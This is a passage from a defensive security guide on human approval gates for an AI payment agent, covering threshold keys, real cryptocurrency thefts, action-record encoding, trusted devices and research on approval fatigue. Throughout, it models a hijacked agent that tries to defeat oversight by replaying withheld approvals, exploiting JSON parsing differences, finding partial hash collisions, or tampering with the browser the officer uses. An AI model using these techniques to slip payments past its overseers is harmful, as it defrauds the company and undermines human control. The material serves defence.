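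A second key on a second device is usually better than a copy of the first key. The officer enrols both on the same day and puts the spare device in a safe. If she loses her phone, the gate removes its key and she uses the spare. The gate must record that both keys are hers and count her as one approver. Otherwise, under a rule that requires two officers, she could sign once with each device and approve the payment alone.

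Spares are harder to use in two-party schemes such as the phone-and-server arrangement, because each share works only with its counterpart. If the verifier accepts two public keys, the holders can create a second split key in advance. Otherwise, they need an encrypted backup of each share, and the same person or program must never be able to open both backups.

### What a second key is worth

Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, and that thefts are independent. The chance that both keys of a 2-of-2 rule are stolen in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which is once in 2,500 years.

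A single event could also take both keys, such as malware spreading through the software that manages all the company's computers. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the total risk becomes 1% + 99% × 0.04%, or 1.04%, which is 26 times as high. Better protection for each key would then hardly help, since halving the individual risk to 1% would lower the total only to 1.01%.

People also lose keys. If each key independently has a 2% chance of being lost, a 2-of-2 rule has a 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, chance of locking its owners out, because losing either key is enough. A 2-of-3 rule locks them out only if they lose at least two keys. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of losing exactly two is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98, and adding the chance of losing all three gives 0.12%. But a thief also needs only two of the three keys. If each key independently has a 2% chance of being stolen, switching from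 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 raises the chance that a thief gets enough keys to sign from 0.04% to 0.12%.

| Signing rule | Thief can sign | Owners are locked out |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 2% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Agent and either officer | 0.08% | 2.04% |

In the last row, a thief needs the agent's key and at least one officer's, so the chance of theft is 2% × 3.96%, or about 0.08%. Nearly all of the lockout risk comes from losing the agent's key, which an officer and the director can replace if the company uses separate keys.

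Two per cent is probably far too low an estimate of the risk for the agent, which reads documents from strangers all day. The scheme is meant to protect against an agent that has already been hijacked, and in that case the thief needs only one officer's key. Adding a second officer so that payments can continue during holidays nearly doubles the risk, from 2% to 3.96%.

### Keys that failed together

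Real thefts suggest that the assumption of independence is often badly wrong. Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity, had a *bridge*, a system that holds money while users move it between blockchains. Withdrawals needed five of nine keys. If each key had an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of a thief getting five that year would be about 1 in 2.7 million.

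On March 23, 2022, attackers obtained five of Ronin's nine signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency linked to the dollar. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) put the loss at $600 million. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the game's maker, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine keys, and the attackers reached all four after deceiving one employee. The fifth key belonged to a separate organization, Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with a rush of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attackers could get the fifth signature from inside Sky Mavis's systems.

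The risk is much higher when the calculation accounts for who controlled which keys. If a single event with a 2% chance each year gives a thief four keys, the thief needs only one of the other five, and the yearly risk rises to 0.19%, about 5,000 times the figure for independent keys. Because of the forgotten permission, the fifth signature came with the other four, so the risk was back at 2%, and the nine-key bridge was roughly as secure as a bridge with one key.

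Harmony, another blockchain company, lost about $100 million from its Horizon bridge in June 2022. The bridge accepted signatures from any two of five keys, according to the security firm Halborn, and thieves stole two. Even on the optimistic assumption that thefts are independent, with each key having a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, thieves would steal at least two of five keys in 0.38% of years, almost ten times as often as they would steal both keys under 2-of-2. The keys were encrypted, but SecurityWeek reports that the thieves decrypted them, and a passphrase gives little protection if the attacker can get it too.

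Harmony is weaker evidence than Ronin about whether keys are compromised together. Howard's *Kill Chain* (2026) sorts the public claims about Harmony by how well they can be checked. The theft is well documented, but the claim that it began when a developer installed malicious software rests only on Harmony's own account. One break-in may have exposed both keys, which would fit that account, but outsiders can't confirm it.

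In June 2026, an attacker seized the token contract of Humanity Protocol, an identity project that used a Safe account to control its tokens on the BNB blockchain. Quantstamp, a security firm, examined the devices. According to its *Investigation Summary* (2026), the attacker sent a director an email that appeared to come from a Korean exchange, took control of his Windows computer and copied three of the Safe's keys from it. According to LeoDex's *Humanity Protocol's $36M Exploit*, the account required only three of its five keys. The founder said the team had meant to spread the keys across four people, and he suspected that somebody had accidentally backed up some of them to that computer during setup. If each key had an independent 2% chance of being stolen each year, at least three of the five would be stolen in the same year about once in 13,000 years.

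Accounts of the Ethereum theft differ. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* reports the company's first finding that the machine held seven keys, including three of the six for an Ethereum Safe. Quantstamp attributes that part of the theft to a single account key. Both accounts agree that the theft involved three BNB keys and a single computer.

These are all successful thefts. Attempts in which a thief gets one key but can't find the next go unreported, so these cases don't show how often several keys fail together. They do show where to look for that risk, and the invoice company should list every person, account and program that can reach both the agent's server and an officer's approval device. The list should include IT staff who can install software on both, as well as any shared password manager.

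### Faults in the signing libraries

An attacker who takes part in a threshold signature may be able to extract the other holder's share without breaking into anything. In 2023, researchers disclosed two groups of faults that allow this, called BitForge and TSSHOCK, in software for splitting ECDSA keys. The affected methods, like Lindell's, use encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each party supplies an encryption key that should be the product of two large prime numbers. A dishonest party could build one from many small primes instead, and some libraries didn't properly check for this.

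The attacker can then learn the remainder when the victim's secret is divided by each small prime. A few remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, if a secret below 105 leaves 1 when divided by 3, 2 when divided by 5, and 3 when divided by 7, it must be 52.

Later versions of the libraries require a proof that the encryption key is well formed, but not everyone adopted them. THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, used an old copy of a library from Binance. Its team checked for BitForge and TSSHOCK in late 2025 and concluded that neither attack worked on that copy. In May 2026, an attacker joined the network as an ordinary signer with a malformed encryption key and made 864 signing attempts fail over two and a half days. Each failure leaked a little of another signer's share. The attacker computed the whole private key and took about $10 million.

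By itself, the known fault would have leaked something in only about one in 131,000 attempts. The attacker combined it with two other faults that made the leak reliable. THORChain says that no audit had identified this route and stresses how much expertise the attack took, though it has an interest in saying both. Binance says it had already fixed all three faults, two in August 2023 and the third in 2024.

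A hijacked agent that holds a key share is in the same position as that attacker. The company should therefore install security fixes for its signing library even if no known attack applies, and ask whether an audit covered the exact version it runs. The officer's device should stop signing after a few failed attempts until somebody has looked into them. THORChain later noted that one signer had caused far more than its share of the failures, which nobody was tracking. An officer who has to approve each attempt would probably notice such a pattern, which would go unnoticed if a server signed automatically.

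The attack did not affect keys for THORChain's other signature type, EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519. The network now plans to switch to DKLs or a Schnorr-based method.

### Refreshing, replacing and revoking

The holders of a split key can change their shares without changing the key, a procedure called *share refresh*. In the first two-party example, the agent's share was 3 and the officer's was 5, adding up to the private key, 8. To refresh the shares, they agree on a random number, say 4. The agent adds it and the officer subtracts it, so the shares become 7 and 1. The total is still 8, so the public key stays the same.

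A thief who copied the agent's share of 3 last month and steals the officer's refreshed share of 1 today gets a sum of 4, which is not the key. When three holders have shares that are points on a line, they refresh them by adding a random line that equals zero at x = 0. This changes every share but not the key, which is the original line's value at x = 0.

Refreshing the shares every month forces a thief to steal both in the same month. If the thefts are independent and equally likely at any time, this lowers the 2-of-2 risk from 0.04% to about 0.003% a year. It doesn't reduce the 1% risk of an event that takes both shares at once. The officer's device also has to delete her old share. If an old phone backup still contains the 5, a thief with the agent's old 3 can compute the key.

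Separate keys need no refresh, because the company can replace them. When the officer gets a new phone, she enrols a new key and the gate removes the old one. Her pending approvals and standing mandates then need new signatures. The company should also cancel any permission that let someone else sign on her behalf. An expiry date on every such permission would have ended the one at Ronin even if nobody remembered to cancel it.

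Removing a key leaves open whether to accept signatures it has already made. The date in a signed record can't be trusted, because a thief who has the key can backdate it. The gate should instead use the time it received each approval, and log that time where neither the agent nor the gate's administrators can change it.

### Responding to a suspected theft

Speed matters most at the beginning. The analysis firm TRM Labs, quoted in Hindustan Times, found that most of the Binance money left in about 20 minutes. Ronin took six days even to notice its theft, and then only because a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. If an officer loses her phone or finds an approval she doesn't remember giving, the company should act in this order:

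1. **Freeze the gate.** One officer is enough, and she shouldn't wait to find out whether the suspicion is right.
2. **Call the bank.** Ask it to block outgoing payments and recall recent ones. Binance says it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of what it lost.
3. **Revoke the key and whatever was near it.** This includes other keys on the same device, waiting approvals, standing mandates and permissions to sign for the officer.
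4. **Keep the device as evidence.** Disconnect it from the network, but don't wipe it. Investigators may need it to find out which other keys the thief copied.
5. **Count the missing keys.** If the thief has too few to satisfy the signing rule, replacing those keys or refreshing the shares is enough. If he may have enough shares to compute a split key, the company must create a new key and, on a blockchain, move the money to a new account.
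6. **Make new keys on clean devices.** Enrol them in person, as before. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) describes moving its servers to infrastructure completely separate from the old, and it replaced all of Sky Mavis's former signing servers within two days of discovering the theft.
7. **Reopen gradually.** Start with low limits and compare every payment with its invoice. Ronin's bridge stayed closed for about three months while outside firms audited it.

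A company can also raise the threshold while it investigates. Ronin raised its threshold from five keys to eight on the day it found the theft, so the five keys the attackers controlled were no longer enough. It had chosen five because some servers kept falling behind, and with a threshold of eight, any two server failures would stop withdrawals.

The other officer needs a warning too. In June 2026, Binance's security team noticed something wrong on an engineer's computer, replaced the machine and changed the affected credentials. But the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were, and in September they targeted another employee.

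## Tying the signature to the action the human sees

An attacker who can't get the officer's key may still get her signature by making her device sign one payment while she believes she is approving another. To prevent this, the action record must describe the payment completely, and the officer must see that record on a screen the attacker can't change.

### An action record, field by field

For the $7,200 invoice, the agent might write a record with these six fields:

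| Field | Value | What a hijacked agent could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay one supplier invoice | Use the approval for something else, such as a monthly payment of $7,200 |
| Recipient | Northfield Paper, account 40071182 | Send the money to any account |
| Amount | 7,200.00 US dollars | Pay any sum |
| Gate | Head office payments | Use the approval again at another of the company's gates |
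| Request number | 58214 | Pay repeatedly until the approval expires |
| Expiry | October 8, 2026, 5 p.m. UTC | Keep the approval and use it months later |

The action field matters even at a gate that only makes payments, because the officer may use the same key elsewhere. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard for approving payments in a web browser, describes an attack that exploits such reuse. A fake shop asks a customer to approve a payment, then sends the resulting signature to her bank's login page. If the bank checks only that the signature is valid, the attacker gets into her account. The draft therefore labels each payment signature with its purpose, and the bank must check the label.

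The gate field matters if the company has a second gate, perhaps for a subsidiary, that accepts the same officers' keys. Each gate has its own list of used request numbers, so number 58214 would still be unused at the second gate after the first had accepted it. If the record didn't name the gate, submitting it to both would pay $7,200 from each company's account. Passkeys give some protection because WebAuthn, the web standard behind them, ties each key to a verified domain name, according to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), but this doesn't separate two gates that share a domain.

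A signed record needs an expiry time as well as a request number. Suppose the officer approves the payment on Monday and the supplier cancels the order on Tuesday. If a hijacked agent has held the record back, its request number is still unused, and the agent could submit it in December. Safe's blockchain accounts have this weakness because a signed Safe transaction contains a number but no expiry time. It stays usable until the account runs another transaction with the same number, so to cancel it, the owners have to sign and run a harmless transaction with that number.

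How long an approval should last depends on the action. Tsipursky argues in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that a narrow permission lasting five minutes is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. Five minutes would be too short for a gate that holds payments for a few hours so that someone can cancel them.

In another of Tsipursky's examples, an employee approves a purchase of machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. He argues that a material change should void the approval. Signing the record's digest is stricter, since even correcting a spelling mistake voids the signature. If small changes are common, the officer can instead sign a record that allows "up to $7,300", but then she has approved every amount up to that limit.

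The company may want to add the invoice number and a hash of the invoice file. Without them, an auditor can't tell which of two $7,200 invoices from Northfield the officer approved.

### One record, one encoding

The officer's device signs a string of bytes, so the device and the gate must read those bytes the same way. Suppose the agent's software writes the account number and then the amount, with nothing between them. A payment of $7,200 to account 40071182 and a payment of $27,200 to account 4007118 both become `400711827200`. The two payments have the same digest, so the officer's signature on one is valid for the other. A separator between the fields prevents this, provided it can't appear inside a field.

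In JSON, a common text format for such records, each value has a name, and a badly formed record might contain `amount` twice, once as 7200 and once as 72000. Some programs use the first value and others use the last. If the approval device uses the first and the gate uses the last, the officer sees $7,200 and the gate pays $72,000. The signature is still valid because both programs checked the same bytes.

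Multiple encodings of the same payment can also cause trouble. JSON allows 7200, 7200.0 and 7.2e3 for the same number, and each gives a different digest. To avoid false alarms, a gate might convert every record to a standard form before it checks the signature. If that gate identifies used records by their original text, the agent can add a space to an old record and submit it again. The signature still passes, but the gate treats the record as new, so the supplier gets paid twice.

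The company should therefore allow only one encoding, with a fixed order of fields, one way to write each number and no repeated field names. RFC 8785 defines such an encoding for JSON. The gate should reject a record in any other encoding rather than repair it.

### What a European payment code covers

EU law already requires a link between the customer's approval and the payment. Under Article 5 of the technical standards for strong customer authentication, which supplement the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the bank or other payment company must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the code the company accepts must match the original amount and payee. If either changes, the code becomes invalid, according to the summary in Gervais's *What proof of human presence must mean*.

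This is called *dynamic linking*. An ordinary six-digit login code isn't linked to any payment, so malicious software on the payer's computer can wait until she types the code, replace Northfield's account number with a thief's, and send the code with the altered payment. With dynamic linking, the code for a $7,200 payment to Northfield won't work for a payment to the thief's account.

The rule doesn't require a digital signature. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), codes may also be based on one-time passwords or other cryptographic methods that meet the security requirements. The method matters in a dispute. A bank that computes the code and texts it to the customer could have produced that code without her, but it couldn't have produced a signature from a key that only she holds.

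The rule is also narrower than the action record, since it mentions neither the invoice nor the purpose of the payment. It leaves a gap for batches too, because the code has to be specific only to the total amount and the payees. Suppose the officer approves a batch that pays Northfield $7,200 and another supplier $27,200. If somebody swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code that covers only those would still be valid. The invoice company should therefore compute its digest from every line of the batch.

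### When the browser shows the payment

A bank could let its customers approve payments with ordinary passkeys by putting the payment details in the challenge. W3C gives three objections to this. The challenge is meant to prevent replay, every bank would have to invent its own format for the details, and WebAuthn doesn't specify that anybody shows them to the customer. Secure Payment Confirmation instead works like this:

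1. The bank gives the merchant a fresh challenge and a list of the customer's passkeys.
2. The merchant passes these to the customer's browser, along with the payee and the amount.
3. The browser itself displays the payment, so that code on the merchant's page can't hide or alter it.
4. The customer agrees and unlocks her passkey, for example with a fingerprint. The passkey signs the challenge and the details that the browser displayed.
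5. The bank checks the signature and compares the signed details with the payment the merchant requested.

The comparison in step 5 is essential because the merchant supplies the payment details to both the bank and the browser. A dishonest merchant could ask the bank for $100 and have the browser show the customer $1. Her signature would be valid, but only for $1, so the bank could reject the $100 payment.

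The method suits online shopping better than supplier invoices. The signed details include the payee's name, web address or both, but have no field for the account number. A request to pay a fraudster's account under Northfield's name would look the same on the screen as a real one. The draft also asks only for passkeys built into the device that runs the browser. If that device is the laptop where the agent runs, the agent may be able to tamper with both the display and the request to sign.

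The W3C specification also includes a test mode in which the browser skips the payment screen and behaves as if the customer had seen and accepted it. The browser should allow this only when a program is controlling it for automated testing. Some AI agents control browsers through similar interfaces, so the officer shouldn't approve payments in a browser that the agent operates. The specification was still a draft in July 2026 and needs two independent implementations before it can advance.

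### Presence, identity and intent

A valid passkey signature can come with evidence about the person who used the device. Products often call all such evidence "human approval", but Gervais argues that they should say which kind they have. WebAuthn Level 3, which became a W3C standard on August 25, 2026, distinguishes two checks. *User presence* means that somebody interacted with the device, usually by touching it. *User verification* means that the device also checked a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint. The user verification result doesn't by itself show which method the device used, so a colleague who knows the officer's PIN may pass as her.

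NIST has a separate requirement, *authentication intent*, which a process meets if the user must respond explicitly to each request. This makes it harder for malicious software to use her key without her knowledge. Pushing a button on the device is enough, but a face scan may not be, because a phone's front camera can capture her face while she is reading the news. NIST then requires an additional action, such as a tap. It also generally requires that entering the key's PIN be a separate step from unlocking the phone, so that she doesn't authorize something merely by checking her messages.

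A person may deliberately approve a request without knowing what it is. Suppose the officer logs in to her email with a security key that has no screen. Malicious software on her laptop displays the usual login page but sends the key a payment request. She touches the key to log in, and the key signs the payment. She was present and intended to authenticate, and the key may have verified her PIN, but she did not know about the payment.

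| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A touch | Somebody was at the device | Who it was |
| A PIN or fingerprint check | The user knew the PIN or matched the enrolled fingerprint | Whether she meant to respond to this request |
| An explicit response to each request | She meant to respond | Which action she thought she was approving |
| A signature on the record that a trusted screen displayed | She had the details of this action in front of her | Whether she read and understood them |

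The screen must take those details from the record. Gervais writes that an agent's assurance that a transfer is safe is no substitute for the recipient and the permissions involved. The agent may explain why it recommends the payment, but the device should keep that explanation visibly separate from the account number and the amount.

### Why the officer needs a device of her own

The email example works because the laptop controls both what the officer sees and what it sends to her security key. Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer's *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (2015) works out when a person can communicate securely with a server through a computer that an attacker fully controls. In its model, people can read, compare and copy messages and make up random values, but they can't encrypt or sign without help.

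If the officer has only the compromised laptop and shares no secret with the gate, the laptop can impersonate each of them to the other. Everything the gate receives comes from the laptop, and since the officer has no secret, the laptop can compute anything she might have typed. The gate therefore can't distinguish her approval from a forged one. Better encryption between the laptop and the gate doesn't help, because the attacker controls one end of the connection.

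A password doesn't solve the problem either. Once the officer types it, the laptop has it and can attach it to any payment. A secret word can work if she has set its meaning with the gate in advance. For example, "heron" could mean "pay Northfield $7,200". But each word works only once, and she needs a different one for every message she might want to send.

Some online voting systems give each voter a printed sheet with a random code for each candidate, and she types the code of her choice. Basin and colleagues count the sheet as a very simple trusted device. The computer can block her vote, but it can't switch it to another candidate because it doesn't have the other codes. This works for an election with six candidates, but a sheet for payments couldn't list every possible combination of account and amount.

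If the officer must be able to approve any payment, the device has to take in information as well as give it out. Basin and colleagues describe a device with a small screen and a secret key that it shares with the server. In the invoice example, it would work as follows:

1. The officer types the payment into her laptop.
2. The laptop sends the payment to the device.
3. The device displays the payment and a code that it has computed from the payment and its key.
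4. The officer checks that this is the payment she typed, and copies the code into the laptop.
5. The laptop sends the payment and the code to the gate, which computes the code again and compares.

If the laptop changes the amount to $72,000 before step 2, she sees $72,000 on the device. If it changes the amount after step 4, the code doesn't match. The laptop can still read the payment or block it. Basin and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to confirm that the server accepts only messages that the person sent. The device doesn't need its own internet connection.

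The gate has the same key as the device, so a signature from the officer's private key would again be better evidence in a dispute.

The proof assumes that the device is honest and that the officer makes the comparison in step 4. *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) also models people who skip such checks. For AI agents, *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that a trusted device or an equivalent is necessary, and that it needs suitably protected channels to the human and the service.

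In the five steps above, the officer wrote the payment herself, so she knows what the device should display. When an agent writes the record, she has to compare it with something else, probably the invoice. If she opens the invoice on the compromised laptop, malicious software can replace the supplier's account number with the thief's before she sees it. The altered invoice would then match the record on her device.

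She needs a source that the laptop can't alter. The gate already has a list of known accounts, so it could send her device a signed note such as "paid 23 times since March 2024" or "new account". The device would check the gate's signature and display the note next to the record. For a new account, she could call the supplier on a number from an old contract.

### Bybit and Radiant Capital

*Blind signing* is signing data whose meaning the approval device doesn't show. It contributed to the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025, which the FBI attributed to North Korea.

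Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a Safe account that required several signatures. That day, staff were making what they thought was a routine transfer to an account for daily withdrawals. Three people signed with hardware wallets, which are small devices that hold a private key. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. Zhou said that all the signers saw the correct destination on Safe's website and that the web address was genuine. But the transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the account.

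The security firm Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, found that attackers had altered program code on Safe's website. When Bybit's staff prepared their transfer, the altered code sent a different transaction to their hardware wallets while still displaying the original. It did not change other customers' transactions. About two minutes after the theft, someone restored clean code to the website. Safe said the attackers had got in through the computer of one of its developers.

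The substituted transaction was a *delegate call*, which runs another contract's code with full power over the account's data. The attackers' contract used this power to replace the address of the account's program with the address of their own, which let them withdraw the money without further signatures. Safe's contract worked correctly, since it received enough valid signatures and carried out what the signers had signed.

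Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, had lost about $50 million in a similar way in October 2024. By its own account, attackers had infected the computers of at least three developers, and three signatures were enough to take control of its contracts. The developers saw ordinary transactions on their screens while their hardware wallets received malicious ones. Some transactions appeared to fail, so the developers signed again, and the attackers kept the signatures they had collected. Nobody became suspicious because such failures are common on a blockchain.

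Additional signers gave little protection in either case. At Bybit, all the signers used the same website, so each could have seen the false transfer even on a clean laptop. If the invoice company requires two officers for its largest payments, they should check the record with different software on different devices. If an officer's request seems to fail, she should check its status at the gate before signing another, because her signature on the first record may still be valid until the record expires or she cancels it.

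### Readable screens, simulations and hashes

The most direct remedy for blind signing is a device that shows the action in words. This is easy for the invoice company, because its action record has six short fields that fit on a phone. It is harder on a blockchain, where a transaction may consist of a contract's address followed by hundreds of characters of encoded instructions. A hardware wallet can't store a description of what every contract does.

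ERC-7730, a proposed Ethereum standard that the hardware-wallet maker Ledger started, tries to solve this with description files. Each file specifies how the wallet should label a particular contract's data, so that the signer sees something like "Send 7,200 USDC to Northfield Paper" instead of code. The wallet must get the file from a source that the attacker can't alter, since a false description would be worse than none. Some contracts will have no file. The Bybit attackers' contract presumably wouldn't have had an approved one, so a wallet could only have warned the signers or refused to sign. Refusing is safer, at least for an account that holds a billion dollars and normally makes one kind of transfer.

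A signer can simulate a transaction before signing it, by running it on a copy of the blockchain to see what it would change. A simulation of Bybit's transaction would have shown that it changed the account's program and sent no ether to the intended destination. But the simulation has to use the same data that the hardware wallet is about to sign. Radiant's developers simulated their transactions and found nothing wrong, because their infected computers gave them harmless transactions to simulate instead of the ones they were signing. A contract can also behave differently when the transaction runs than it did in the simulation, for instance if its owner has since changed a setting. The simulation should therefore be run on a separate computer, shortly before the transaction runs.

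Many devices can display a transaction's digest, or hash, even if they can't show what the transaction does. The officer can enter the intended transaction on a second computer, compute its digest there and compare it with the one on the device. The second computer must compute the digest without relying on the website being checked. At Bybit, the digest of the transfer shown on the website would have differed from the digest on the hardware wallets.

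A typical digest has 64 characters, each with 16 possible values, and an officer in a hurry might compare only the first four and the last four. Because the agent writes the records, it can prepare many versions of a harmless payment and many of a theft, changing a detail that nobody would notice, and look for a pair that agrees in those eight characters. Eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible values, and 65,536 versions of each payment make about 4.3 billion pairs, so the chance of at least one match is about 63%. A laptop can compute the 131,072 digests in less than a second. If the officer compared 16 characters, the agent would need about 4.3 billion versions of each payment, which is slower but still feasible.

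The officer can compare all 64 characters, or software on a device the agent can't reach can compare them for her. The gate can also add its own random number to each record after the agent submits it. The agent then can't search for a matching pair in advance, and each attempt has one chance in 4.3 billion of matching the eight characters she checks.

Comparing digests is a poor substitute for reading the account number on an ordinary invoice. It is more useful for things that don't fit on a small screen, such as a software release or a batch of 500 payments.

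### Approving work that does not exist yet

So far, the officer has always had a finished record to approve. But agents also receive tasks whose result nobody knows at the start. Sambrook and Sovio's signing software checks a hash registered in advance or else asks a person. They illustrate the difference between the two kinds of task with two requests to a coding agent.

In one case, a programmer has reviewed an exact change to the code, called a patch, and asks the agent only to apply it and sign the result. She can register the hash of the patch before the agent starts. The agent has no access to the function that stores the hash, so text planted in a document can't make the agent approve a different patch.

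In the other case, the programmer asks the agent to find a bug and fix it. The agent hasn't written the fix yet, so there is no hash to register and a person has to decide. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the less a user can specify in advance, the less the guarantee can depend on exact checks, until it depends only on the human's decision.

Their system keeps only the most recently approved hash. This is inconvenient if a programmer has approved several patches, but keeping a list would be risky. Suppose she approves patches A and B, then finds a security hole in A and decides not to use that patch. If A's hash stayed on the list, a hijacked agent could still get A signed. A company that wants to approve several things in advance should give each approval its own request number and expiry time, and let the approver cancel it.

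The invoice company has both kinds of work. It pays the same rent to the same account every month, so the officer can sign the next twelve records in January, each with its own request number and a date range in which the gate may pay it. She can't do this for supplier invoices that haven't arrived. If she signs the instruction "pay this month's invoices", she has signed a standing mandate, and the gate can enforce only the limits she included.

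With software, the reviewer can wait to sign until the work is finished. The programmer's instruction "fix the login bug" may be enough for the agent to start writing, but it shouldn't authorize the agent to publish the result. The agent submits the finished patch, and the gate computes its hash and records it in the action record. The reviewer downloads the patch from the gate to a computer the agent doesn't control, reads the changed lines there, and has that computer check the patch's hash against the one on her approval device. If the agent then changes even one character, the gate has to request a new signature.

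## What studies show about rubber-stamping and approval fatigue

An officer can have the exact payment record on a trusted screen and still rubber-stamp it, or approve it without examining it. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in an approver's care as requests accumulate, so an officer who never read any requests is rubber-stamping but isn't fatigued. The *miss rate*, the share of bad requests that the approver approves, matters most to the company because a careful officer who can't recognize a bad payment lets through just as much money as a careless one.

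### Why the approval rate proves little

Companies often have figures for how many requests their staff approve, and a figure such as 99% can look alarming. But if 99% of the requests are good, a perfect approver also approves 99%. Suppose four officers each receive 1,000 requests, of which ten are bad:

| Officer | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Approval rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
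| Catches every bad request | 990 | 0 | 99% | 0% |
| Misses three | 990 | 3 | 99.3% | 30% |
| Approves everything | 990 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses ten good requests by mistake and no bad ones | 980 | 10 | 99% | 100% |

The first and last officers have the same approval rate, although one stops every bad payment and the other stops none. Approval fatigue is even harder to detect from approval rates, because detecting it requires comparing how carefully the same person reviews payments early and late.

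The company can't easily work out the miss rate from its own records either. Ten large payments a day come to about 2,500 a year. If one in 1,000 is bad, the officer sees two or three bad payments a year, and the company may never hear about the ones she missed. Catching three out of three doesn't show that she is reliable, because an officer who misses 63% of bad payments would catch three in a row about once in 20 tries. Most of what is known about miss rates therefore comes from experiments in which researchers planted faults and counted how many of them participants caught.

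### Faults that hardly ever occur

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed volunteers pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent objects and asked whether each contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

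These are rates per tool. The total number of misses was lower when tools were rarer. A 7% miss rate means 35 misses in 1,000 pictures with 500 tools, while a 30% miss rate means three misses in 1,000 pictures with ten tools. Similarly, a company that reduces the number of bad requests still loses less money, but its officer becomes more likely to miss each one that remains.

People may miss rare targets because they answer too fast. They learn that the answer is nearly always "nothing there", so they start giving it sooner. In one later experiment, observers who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes, which suggests that they had seen the target but answered too quickly. But haste may not explain every miss. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group also made people answer more slowly, and this did not help them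 find more of the rare targets.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. The targets these people look for are much rarer than the tools in the experiment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, for example, puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 0.115%.

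How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They were playing for fun and nobody's safety depended on them, so the 27% is weak evidence of how professionals would perform. The pattern is still worrying for the invoice company. If its officer refuses a duplicate invoice every week, she may correctly believe that she catches mistakes all the time, yet still miss the one invoice in five years on which somebody has changed a regular supplier's account number.

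A screener in these experiments has to find an object that could be anywhere in a cluttered picture, while the officer reads six fields that are always in the same place. She only has to compare the account number with another, not search for it. Her miss rate for rare faults could therefore be well below 30%. The experiments give good reason to expect that rate to rise as bad payments become rarer, but no reason to expect a particular figure.

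### The same screen again and again

Repetition can dull attention even when the thing to look out for is common. Psychologists use the term *habituation* for a response that weakens with repetition. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) measured it in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* by showing people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repetition. The team's journal article, *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), reports on 25 people in the scanner and 80 in a second experiment that tracked their mouse movements.

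Less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, because someone who recognizes a warning needs less effort to read it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore ran two longer experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, but only the second measured what people decided.

In the first, 15 people lay in a scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days and rated the severity of warnings while researchers tracked their eyes. Their eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

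The second experiment is much closer to approving payments. The researchers set up an app store and told students that somebody else ran it. On each of 15 weekdays, the students had to install and rank three apps on their own phones. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app would get. The researchers told the students to refuse any app whose list included one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. The students had to pass a quiz on the four permissions before they started, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

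The analysis covered 102 students, who saw 7,248 permission screens, 2,695 of which asked for a forbidden permission. Students whose screens always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. Among students whose screens kept changing in appearance, refusals fell less, from 87% to 76%.

This result should worry the invoice company. The students saw an average of fewer than five screens a day, about half as many as the officer. Bad screens made up 37% of the total, so their rarity can't explain the decline. The researchers estimated that each additional screen lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. Over 70 screens, that compounds to leave about 15% of the original odds, and the officer reaches 70 payments in seven working days.

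Habituation may not be the whole explanation. The students kept installing risky apps without any harm to their phones or credit cards, so some may have reasonably concluded that the apps were harmless. In a survey afterwards, they still rated the forbidden permissions as very worrying, with an average of 6.03 on a scale of 1 to 7, but people don't always act on what they say in surveys. Refusing an app also took effort, because the student had to pick another, which might be risky too. The officer is in a similar position, since most of the payments she approves without reading turn out fine, and refusing one means a delay and probably a phone call from the supplier.

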